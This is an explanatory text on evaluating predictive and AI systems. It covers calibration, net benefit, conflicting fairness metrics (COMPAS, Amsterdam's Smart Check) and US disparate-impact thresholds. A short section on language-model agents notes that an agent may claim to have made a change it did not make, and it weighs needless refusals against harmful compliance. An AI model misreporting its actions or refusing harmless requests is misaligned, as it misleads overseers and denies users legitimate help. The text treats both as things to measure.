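The threshold p* is a probability, but a score of 70 from the benefit-claims tool doesn't mean a 70% chance of fraud. In the office's test, half of the claims scoring above 85 were fraudulent, as were 17% of those between 70 and 85 and 4% of those between 50 and 70. A 10% chance of fraud therefore corresponds to a score of around 70. A system is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the claims it rates at 10% turn out to be fraudulent.

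A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the results would then recommend advanced surgery to no one. Calibration matters more than ranking when people act on the number itself, for example by comparing it with a threshold based on the harm each kind of error does, or by telling a patient their risk. Only the ranking matters if investigators take the 500 highest scores.

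A model that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. Elkan proves a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes but frauds and honest claims otherwise look the same as before. By his formula, a claim with a 10% chance of fraud in an office where 2% of claims are fraudulent would have a 38% chance in an office where 10% are. If the second office used the first one's cutoff without correcting the probabilities, it would fail to investigate many claims that it should.

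ADNEX had a milder version of this problem. The 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it with a simple statistical adjustment that raised the probabilities and left the ranking unchanged, and compared the results at a threshold of 10%:

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
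| F-score (β = 1) | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Recall | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

A hospital that judged the model by accuracy or F-score would have rejected the recalibrated version, even though its probabilities were closer to the true risks. Recalibration put about 13 more women with cancer above the threshold, and about 105 more women with benign tumours. That is about eight unnecessary operations for each extra cancer found, just under the nine that are acceptable at a 10% threshold, so net benefit barely changed. Someone who thought nine was too many would have preferred the original model's decisions, and could have approximated them by applying a higher threshold to the recalibrated probabilities.

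This is the main reason Van Calster and colleagues advise against judging clinical models by accuracy or F-score. They call a metric "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the true probabilities. They also want each metric either to ignore the harm errors do entirely or to account for it correctly. Of the 32 metrics they reviewed, 17 met both conditions and only the F-score with β = 1 met neither. They recommend AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps these recommendations. The recommendations are for medicine, but the reasoning applies to any system that estimates a probability that someone then acts on.

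### When harms don't share a scale

A cost ratio assumes that someone can weigh a month without benefits against a sum of public money. This raises the same ethical objection as weighing a missed melanoma against wasted appointments.

Any cutoff seems to imply a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if the managers who choose it find the comparison distasteful. An office that chooses 70 over both 85 and 50 behaves as though a missed fraud were as bad as somewhere between 5 and 22 false flags. This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, but it doesn't make the trade fair. Net benefit adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, and here the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers while the losses fall on a few hundred claimants. People also disagree about how bad each harm is. Flores and colleagues mention prostate cancer screening, where a false positive can lead to treatment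 that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh that risk differently against the risk of dying.

An office can deal with some of this by testing a range of ratios and preventing certain harms by rule instead of weighing them in the calculation. For example, it might decide never to suspend a payment until an officer has read the file. That would protect honest claimants better than any change of metric, and would also lower C_FP for everyone the tool flags.

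### One combined score or several requirements

Comparing tools on a single score always produces a winner, but comparing them on several metrics may not, because one tool can have better recall and another better precision. Hand and colleagues' 2024 paper notes that comparisons over several metrics can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A weighted sum avoids this, but it is just another metric, whose weights somebody has to defend.

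Separate minimums can force a bad choice, even though they look stricter. Requiring 80% recall would push the office to a cutoff of 50, where the net benefit at nine to one is 0.0067, compared with 0.0111 at a cutoff of 70. Van Calster and colleagues make a similar objection to rules such as "find at least 90% of cancers". The decision threshold needed to meet such a rule, and so the number of false alarms per cancer found, may vary widely depending on how common the cancer is and how well the model separates patients.

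In a combined score, a good result on one error can offset a terrible result on another. If a missed fraud counts as 30 false flags, the cutoff of 50 scores best even though it sends 1,020 honest people to investigators. A manager who wanted that outcome could also argue for the higher ratio after seeing the results. So it seems best to use net benefit to choose among tools and cutoffs, and to add a few separate limits for harms the office won't accept in exchange for any benefit. For instance, a 5% cap on the false positive rate would rule out the cutoff of 50 whatever the ratio. Differences between groups also need their own metrics, since the overall score can be good while results for some claimants are much worse.

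### Systems that write text or act

Suppose the office adds a language-model assistant that answers claimants' questions and can update their records. A system that takes such actions by itself is usually called an agent. The assistant has no single score to compare with a cutoff, but the same four steps apply.

The obvious metric is task success, the share of test tasks the agent completes. Testers should check the outcome and not just the agent's closing message, because an agent can report that it has changed an address when it hasn't. They should also sort the failures by harm. If two agents each succeed 95% of the time, one that hands the remaining tasks to a human does less harm than one that sends money to the wrong account.

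An average success rate also conceals inconsistency. Imagine two agents that both succeed in 75% of attempts. Agent A always completes three-quarters of the tasks and never completes the others. Agent B has a 75% chance on every task, every time. If testers run each task eight times, the results look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| Tasks with at least one success in eight | 75% | over 99.9% |
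| Tasks with eight successes in eight | 75% | 10% |

Developers often call the middle measure pass@k and the last one pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can easily recognise a good answer and discard the rest, as a programmer can with automatic tests. Each claimant who asks the assistant to change their bank details gets only one attempt, so pass^k is closer to what the office needs to know. Agent A may still be the better choice because staff can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

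Language models can also do harm by helping with things they shouldn't. Testers measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, and needless refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful compliance, so neither figure is very informative alone. Some of the harmless test requests should look suspicious, such as a claimant asking what happens if they forgot to declare income.

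Base rates matter here as much as they do in fraud detection. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. One model fulfils 10% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones. A more cautious model fulfils 5% and refuses 4%. The cautious model prevents five harmful answers but refuses 2,997 more harmless requests, or about 600 for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals would be easy to justify if the harmful answers were instructions for making a nerve agent, but not if they were tips on padding an expenses claim, so it makes sense to set the balance separately for each type of harm. It also matters that persistent attackers need only one success. A model that complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. For severe harms, testers should therefore report the chance of at least one failure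 over many attempts.

All these figures depend on someone judging whether an answer was good, harmful or a refusal. Often the judge is another language model, because human graders are slow and expensive. Either kind of grader makes errors of its own, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out. If a share q of answers is truly good, and the grader accepts a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones, the measured success rate is

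q × s + (1 − q) × f

If an assistant gives good answers 70% of the time, and a lenient grader accepts 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the measured rate is 81%, enough to pass a threshold of 80%. This grader would agree with a perfect judge on 87% of answers, but overall agreement, like accuracy, combines two errors with different consequences. The office should have experts grade a random sample without seeing the AI grader's verdicts, and separately report the grader's acceptance rates for good answers (s) and bad answers (f). It can then correct the measured rate: (0.81 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) is roughly 70%. The sample should include plenty of bad answers, because a lenient grader makes most of its errors on them.

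Experts also disagree with each other, especially about tone or completeness, so at least two should grade the same answers independently. If their grades often differ, the office needs a clearer definition of a good answer before it can trust a score from any grader, human or AI.

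## Choosing fairness metrics that cannot all be met at once

Experts who agree on which claims were fraudulent can still disagree about whether a tool treats two groups of claimants fairly. Fairness has several sensible measures, and a tool that treats the groups equally by one usually treats them unequally by another. The office has to decide which measure matters most for its use.

### What each metric compares

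Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the criteria that come up most often. Each answers a different complaint:

- Equal selection rates (statistical or demographic parity) means that the tool flags the same share of each group. The complaint is "people like me get investigated more often".
- Equal false positive rates means that honest people in each group run the same risk of a false flag. The complaint is "I did nothing wrong, and I'd have been safer in the other group".
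- Equal false negative rates means that the tool misses the same share of true cases in each group. In fraud detection, the complaint is that another group gets away with more. If a flag brings help instead of an investigation, the complaint comes from people in need whom the tool passed over.
- Equal precision (predictive parity) means that a flag is right equally often in each group. The complaint is "they investigate people like me on weaker evidence".
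- Calibration within groups means that a given score carries the same probability of fraud in each group. The complaint is "my 70 doesn't mean what your 70 means".

Suppose the welfare office splits its test results by age. Of the 10,000 claimants, 2,000 are under 30, and 4% of their claims are fraudulent, compared with 1.5% among older claimants. At the usual cutoff of 70, the results might look like this:

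| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 60 | 90 |
| Flagged and honest | 140 | 210 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 3.8% |
| False positive rate | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |

An honest 25-year-old is nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest 50-year-old. Yet the office could correctly answer that a flag is equally reliable at any age and that the tool misses the same share of frauds in both groups.

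A tool can have either calibration or equal precision without the other. Claims scoring above 85 are more often fraudulent than those just above 70. Even if each score corresponded to the same fraud rate in both age groups, precision would be higher for the older group if a larger share of its flagged claims scored above 85.

### Why the metrics conflict

An identity in Chouldechova's paper links four of these quantities and follows from counting the people in a group of size N with base rate p.

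1. The group contains p × N true cases, and the tool finds a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore p × N × (1 − FNR).
2. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. At a precision of 60%, that is two false flags for every three correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without the property gives the false positive rate:

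FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases found | 350 | 210 |
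| People wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People without the property | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Group A has more true cases, so the tool correctly flags more of its members, and false flags rise in proportion. Because Group A also has fewer innocent people, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

If a developer lowered group A's false positive rate to 20%, the groups would become unequal on another measure. If the tool still found 350 true cases in group A, its precision there would be 78%, and members of group B could complain that flags on them were right only 60% of the time. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool could find only 150 of group A's 500 true cases, or 30%, compared with 70% in group B.

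Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores before anyone chooses a cutoff. They show that a scoring method can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that they match observed frequencies. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that everyone else does too.

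The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of true cases and x the average score of the others, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). With a base rate of 0.5, x equals 1 − y. With a base rate of 0.3, it equals only 0.43 × (1 − y). Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

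Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee a useful tool. Giving everyone the same score, equal to the base rate, would meet them all without helping the office distinguish between people. Kleinberg and his co-authors also stress that the theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a caseworker who estimates probabilities by hand faces the same conflict.

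### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that rates US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that the tool wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend at almost twice the rate it did for white defendants.

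Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, analysed the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias on the grounds that the scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high score was about as likely to be right for a black defendant as for a white one.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the data | 51% | 39% |
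| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Both sides' figures were correct and came from the same counts. Putting the first three rows into Chouldechova's identity gives the precision in the last row. ProPublica had published these precision figures itself. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS correctly predicted recidivism at roughly the same rate for both groups, 63% and 59%.

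The two sides looked at the tool from different positions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which is what precision measures. ProPublica argued in its answer to Northpointe that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly labels as future criminals. The false positive rate is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend gets that label anyway, and this is what such a defendant wants to know.

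Chouldechova reanalyzed the data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants and confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had roughly equal precision at cutoffs of 4 or higher. She concluded that the difference in error rates followed directly from equal precision and unequal base rates. Some difference was unavoidable under those conditions, but they don't determine its size. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended.

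Some critics thought a cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance in false positive rates at 7 too. She also calculated its effect under a simple sentencing policy in which everyone rated high-risk gets a longer penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, black defendants who never reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who never reoffended, and equal precision would not prevent this.

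*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its dataset, which neither side had noticed at first. The mistake inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers precision but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The mistake therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects Northpointe's precision figures, but the two still conflict as long as the corrected base rates differ.

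### What the theorems take for granted

Both results are about recorded outcomes. In the COMPAS data, a "reoffender" is someone with a new arrest on record, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the person. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police catch 90% of them in one neighbourhood and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests would give higher scores, on average, to people from the more heavily policed neighbourhood, and both results would apply even though people in the two neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

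A difference in recorded base rates does not by itself excuse a difference in false positive rates. Evaluators first have to examine how the records were produced.

### How close a system can get

In addition, the theorems rule out only exact equality. Kleinberg and his co-authors do prove an approximate version, in which a system can nearly meet their three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. But this result describes what happens as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, and an organisation might accept gaps of a few percentage points.

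Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explore that middle ground. They allow the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision each to differ slightly between groups, and look for combinations that satisfy the identity. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the base rates are 30% and 40%:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 40% | Gap (percentage points) |
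|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality on two metrics | | | |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 31% | 11 |
| Small gaps on all three | | | |
| Precision | 57.5% | 62.5% | 5 |
| False negative rate | 27.5% | 32.5% | 5 |
| False positive rate | 23% | 27% | 4 |

If two of the metrics must be exactly equal across groups, the third has to absorb all of the disparity. If a small gap is allowed in each, all three gaps can stay within five points.

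Bell and colleagues also tested whether models can achieve the combinations that the arithmetic permits. In experiments on five real datasets, they found large sets of models that met all three criteria within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. Before building a model, a developer can do a rough check of whether the criteria can be met together, using only the base rates and the largest gaps the organisation would accept.

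Better predictions also lower the false positive rates and narrow the percentage-point gap between groups. With a precision of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, groups with base rates of 50% and 30% must have false positive rates of 10% and 4%, instead of 47% and 20%. Improving the tool for the worse-served group is therefore a more attractive remedy than redistributing errors.

Bell and colleagues also found that fair models were easier to find when the organisation could select only a few people. This may be partly because flagging few people keeps the false positive rate close to zero in every group, which keeps the gap in percentage points small. For example, the benefit-claims tool has identical precision and false negative rates for both age groups, and its false positive rates are only 4.6 points apart, so it would satisfy all three criteria with a five-point margin. Yet honest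 young claimants are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as honest older ones. After choosing a metric, an organisation therefore still has to decide whether to limit the difference or the ratio between groups, and what limit to set.

Developers can also adjust a finished model's decisions. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimisation method for this, developed at LinkedIn. The method searches for the adjustment that comes closest to equalising selection rates, error rates and precision at once. In the paper's experiments, it improved fairness on the different definitions with little loss of performance. Giving each group its own cutoff needs legal advice, though. Two people with the same score might get different decisions because of their age or nationality, which could amount to direct discrimination.

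A system that passes every chosen test can still be unfair in ways nobody tested. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in some other respect. For example, a model can have equal error rates for men and women, and for citizens and non-citizens, but a higher error rate for women who aren't citizens. Like the earlier theorems, this one leaves room for approximate fairness. Testing is still worthwhile, but a pass is only limited evidence that a system is fair.

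### How to choose

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree from the Aequitas project for choosing among the criteria. Its first question is whether fairness means fair representation or fair errors. Equal selection rates suit an organisation that wants to widen access, for instance by admitting more students from under-represented groups. Chouldechova likewise thinks this criterion fits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

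If errors are the concern, the developer has to ask how far to trust the labels, the recorded outcomes that count as correct answers, because faults in them distort every error metric. If caseworkers have been quicker to record fraud by immigrants, an honest immigrant flagged by the model may count as a true positive, and the measured false positive rate will be too low. Selection rates don't depend on the labels, so they are worth checking in any case. The handbook also suggests counterfactual fairness, which means checking whether the decision would change if the person belonged to another group and the model's inputs were adjusted for the effects of that difference. It acknowledges that people rarely agree on the causal map this requires.

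The handbook describes the labels in most datasets as trustworthy. That seems too optimistic for fraud detection, where the labels often reflect who someone chose to investigate. A careful office would have two officers independently judge a sample of old cases without seeing the claimants' names or nationalities, then compare their judgments with the recorded labels.

The next question is whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. A punitive intervention, such as suspending payments, hurts people who get it by mistake, so false positives matter most. With an assistive one, such as extra tutoring, the harm falls on people who need it and don't get it, so false negatives matter most. What remains is to decide whose position to take:

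| Concerned about | Punitive use: compare | Assistive use: compare |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | People wrongly left out, as a share of the whole group |
| People who received the decision | Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (1 − precision) | Share of people not helped who needed help |
| People whom the error can harm | False positive rate | False negative rate |

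If an organisation can help only a small fraction of those in need, the handbook advises comparing recall across groups. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so equalising one equalises the other, but the ratios between groups can be very different. If a programme reaches 2% of needy men and 4% of needy women, recall is twice as high for women, while the false negative rates of 98% and 96% are nearly the same. The handbook's tree is more reliable than its formulas, because the formula it prints for equalized odds (equal false positive rates and equal recall) is actually the formula for precision.

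For the welfare office, whose flags suspend payments, the false positive rate seems the best main metric. It measures the risk that an honest person's payments will be suspended, and honest people have the strongest claim not to be harmed. The office should still report precision and the false negative rate by group, because equalising the false positive rate across groups may make these worse.

Missing data can limit this choice. Once the tool is in use, staff investigate mainly the claims it flags, so they learn its precision but not how many of the unflagged claims are honest or fraudulent. To estimate the false positive and false negative rates, they would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

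EU law doesn't settle which fairness metric to use. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that the AI Act does not define bias, and that EU law allows a seemingly neutral rule to disadvantage a protected group (indirect discrimination) if a legitimate aim and appropriate means justify it. Judges weigh this case by case, so a result on any single metric is unlikely to decide a dispute by itself. Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", or picking whichever metric makes the system look fair, which is a good reason to record the choice of metric before seeing results.

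### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam applied much of this advice to a real welfare system. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to decide which benefit applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project in detail, using the city's code and tests the city ran for the journalists on data it could not legally share.

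The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" somewhat subjectively.

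The city chose to equalise what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation, which can include home visits and demands for bank statements, harms people, so every group should bear the same burden. It rejected comparing precision across groups because it thought precision measured the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

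Figures for the original model show how much depended on this choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. COMPAS showed the same pattern. These figures imply that staff had labelled about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases as worth investigating.

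The city's metric is easy to defend to the public, but equal scores can still leave honest applicants in one group at higher risk of being wrongly flagged. This happens when a smaller share of that group is honest, because the wrongful flags fall on fewer people. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have had reason to object, especially if biased labels had raised the group's recorded base rate.

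In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Human experts checked the ones it flagged, and the test had no consequences for applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they were biased in the opposite direction. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine investigation, calls this comparison important and says organisations rarely make it before deploying such a system.

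Developers then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in precision grew, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before. Under the theorems, the gaps cannot all close completely, but a more accurate model can narrow several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point slightly when it describes such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

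After these results, the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was not persuaded and warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off.

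The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias returned with its direction reversed:

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

Some of this may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, the number for women would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated the sexes identically, so the bias results alone are weaker evidence against the model than they look.

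The model also failed at its main job, since investigations increased but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so a score of 0.56 probably indicated a much lower chance that an application was worth investigating in the pilot than in training. Raising the threshold could have reduced investigations, but it would not obviously have removed the differences between groups.

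The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said that continuing would have been very hard to justify after the pilot revealed so much bias. The city kept to the definition of fairness it had chosen, although it could have pointed to another metric on which the model looked better.

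When the pilot was stopped, the work went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

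## Setting the largest acceptable difference between groups

Amsterdam ended its pilot after the model was found to be 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A gap of 2% would probably not have troubled anyone. The best-known limit on acceptable gaps comes from US employment law, where a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another.

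### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.70. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact" and generally don't treat a higher ratio as such evidence. However, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it.

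The 80% figure is a compromise. In the early 1970s, California's fair employment commission asked a panel of specialists to write guidelines on hiring tests. Some members wanted a limit of 70% and others wanted 90%. Many also wanted a statistical test but thought it would be too difficult for the staff enforcing the guidelines. Four federal agencies adopted the 80% rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

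An employer that falls below 0.80 has not necessarily broken the law. The rule helps to identify "disparate impact", which means that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court accepted this as a form of discrimination in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991. A case now has three steps:

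1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The impact ratio matters only for the first step. A strength test for firefighters with a ratio of 0.50 might be lawful, while a résumé filter with a ratio of 0.85 might be unlawful.

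The rule also works poorly outside hiring, because the result depends on which outcome the tester counts. The benefit-claims tool flags 10% of claimants under 30 for investigation and 3.75% of older ones. If the tester counts not being flagged as selection, the rates are 90% and 96.25%, and the tool passes with a ratio of 0.94. It fails if the tester compares the rates of investigation instead, because the ratio is then 0.38.

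### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already withdrawn *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools. In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

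The main legal argument appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June. Such opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind courts. The department's lawyers concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. One of their examples is New Haven, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

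The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the worker would have to prove that any alternative is "equally effective". The opinion's concern about incentives is reasonable, because the quickest way to improve a ratio may be to treat applicants differently by race, which Title VII forbids. But an AI tool could pass the proposed test very easily. A vendor that trains a résumé screener on past performance reviews can nearly always argue plausibly that the screener is related to the job, even if it predicts performance badly.

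Several agencies have taken the same approach. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

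The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which warns that such dates often slip. The plan has since gone to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

Title VII itself has not changed, though. Rejected applicants can still sue under it, and states can enforce their own laws. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying traditional civil rights law to AI, calls that law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. The National Law Review adds that rescission would take away an officially approved method that employers have relied on to prove that a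 test is related to the job. Employers would therefore be unwise to stop calculating impact ratios, even though a ratio of 0.79 is now unlikely to prompt a federal investigation.

### Impact ratios and significance tests

A ratio measures the size of a difference but ignores how many people it rests on. A significance test checks whether chance could easily produce a difference at least that large. For two selection rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual statistic is

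z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for everyone together. If both groups really had the same chance of selection, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is "statistically significant".

The two methods can give opposite answers:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
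| Applicants in each group | 10,000 | 20 |
| Selected from group A | 5,000 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 4,500 (45%) | 7 (35%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| z | 7.1 | 0.96 |
| Significance test | Fail | Pass |

Chance is not a credible explanation for the gap at the large employer, where 500 more people from group B would have been successful if its members had been selected at group A's rate. The small employer's gap is three people. If it had picked its 17 successful applicants at random, one group would have got at least three more places than the other 52% of the time.

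Large employers therefore do well under the four-fifths rule. An employer that selects 50% of the group with the highest selection rate can select as few as 40% of another group and still pass. If that other group has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 fewer of them are selected than at the 50% rate. Small employers do better under a significance test, because they rarely have enough applicants for a gap to be statistically significant. Applicants rejected by a large employer would thus prefer the significance test, while those rejected by a small one would prefer the four-fifths rule.

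The four-fifths rule raises many false alarms in small samples. If two groups of 20 each have a true selection rate of 50%, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. Significance tests can flag very small differences when samples are very large. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% give a z of 2.8, although few people would call that difference important.

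The more serious weakness of significance tests, for anyone setting a pass threshold, is that a developer can pass by testing fewer people. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another:

| People tested in each group | Impact ratio | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.6 | No |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 | No |
| 200 | 0.80 | 2.0 | Yes, barely |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.5 | Yes |

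The gap between groups is the same in every row. A vendor that tests 100 people per group can truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", while a more careful rival that tests 1,000 per group has to report a highly significant one. In a small test, the phrase may show only that the test was too small to detect anything but a large difference, even though it sounds like evidence of equality. The UK's National Physical Laboratory used the lack of a statistically significant difference as its standard when it called police face recognition "equitable" at certain settings.

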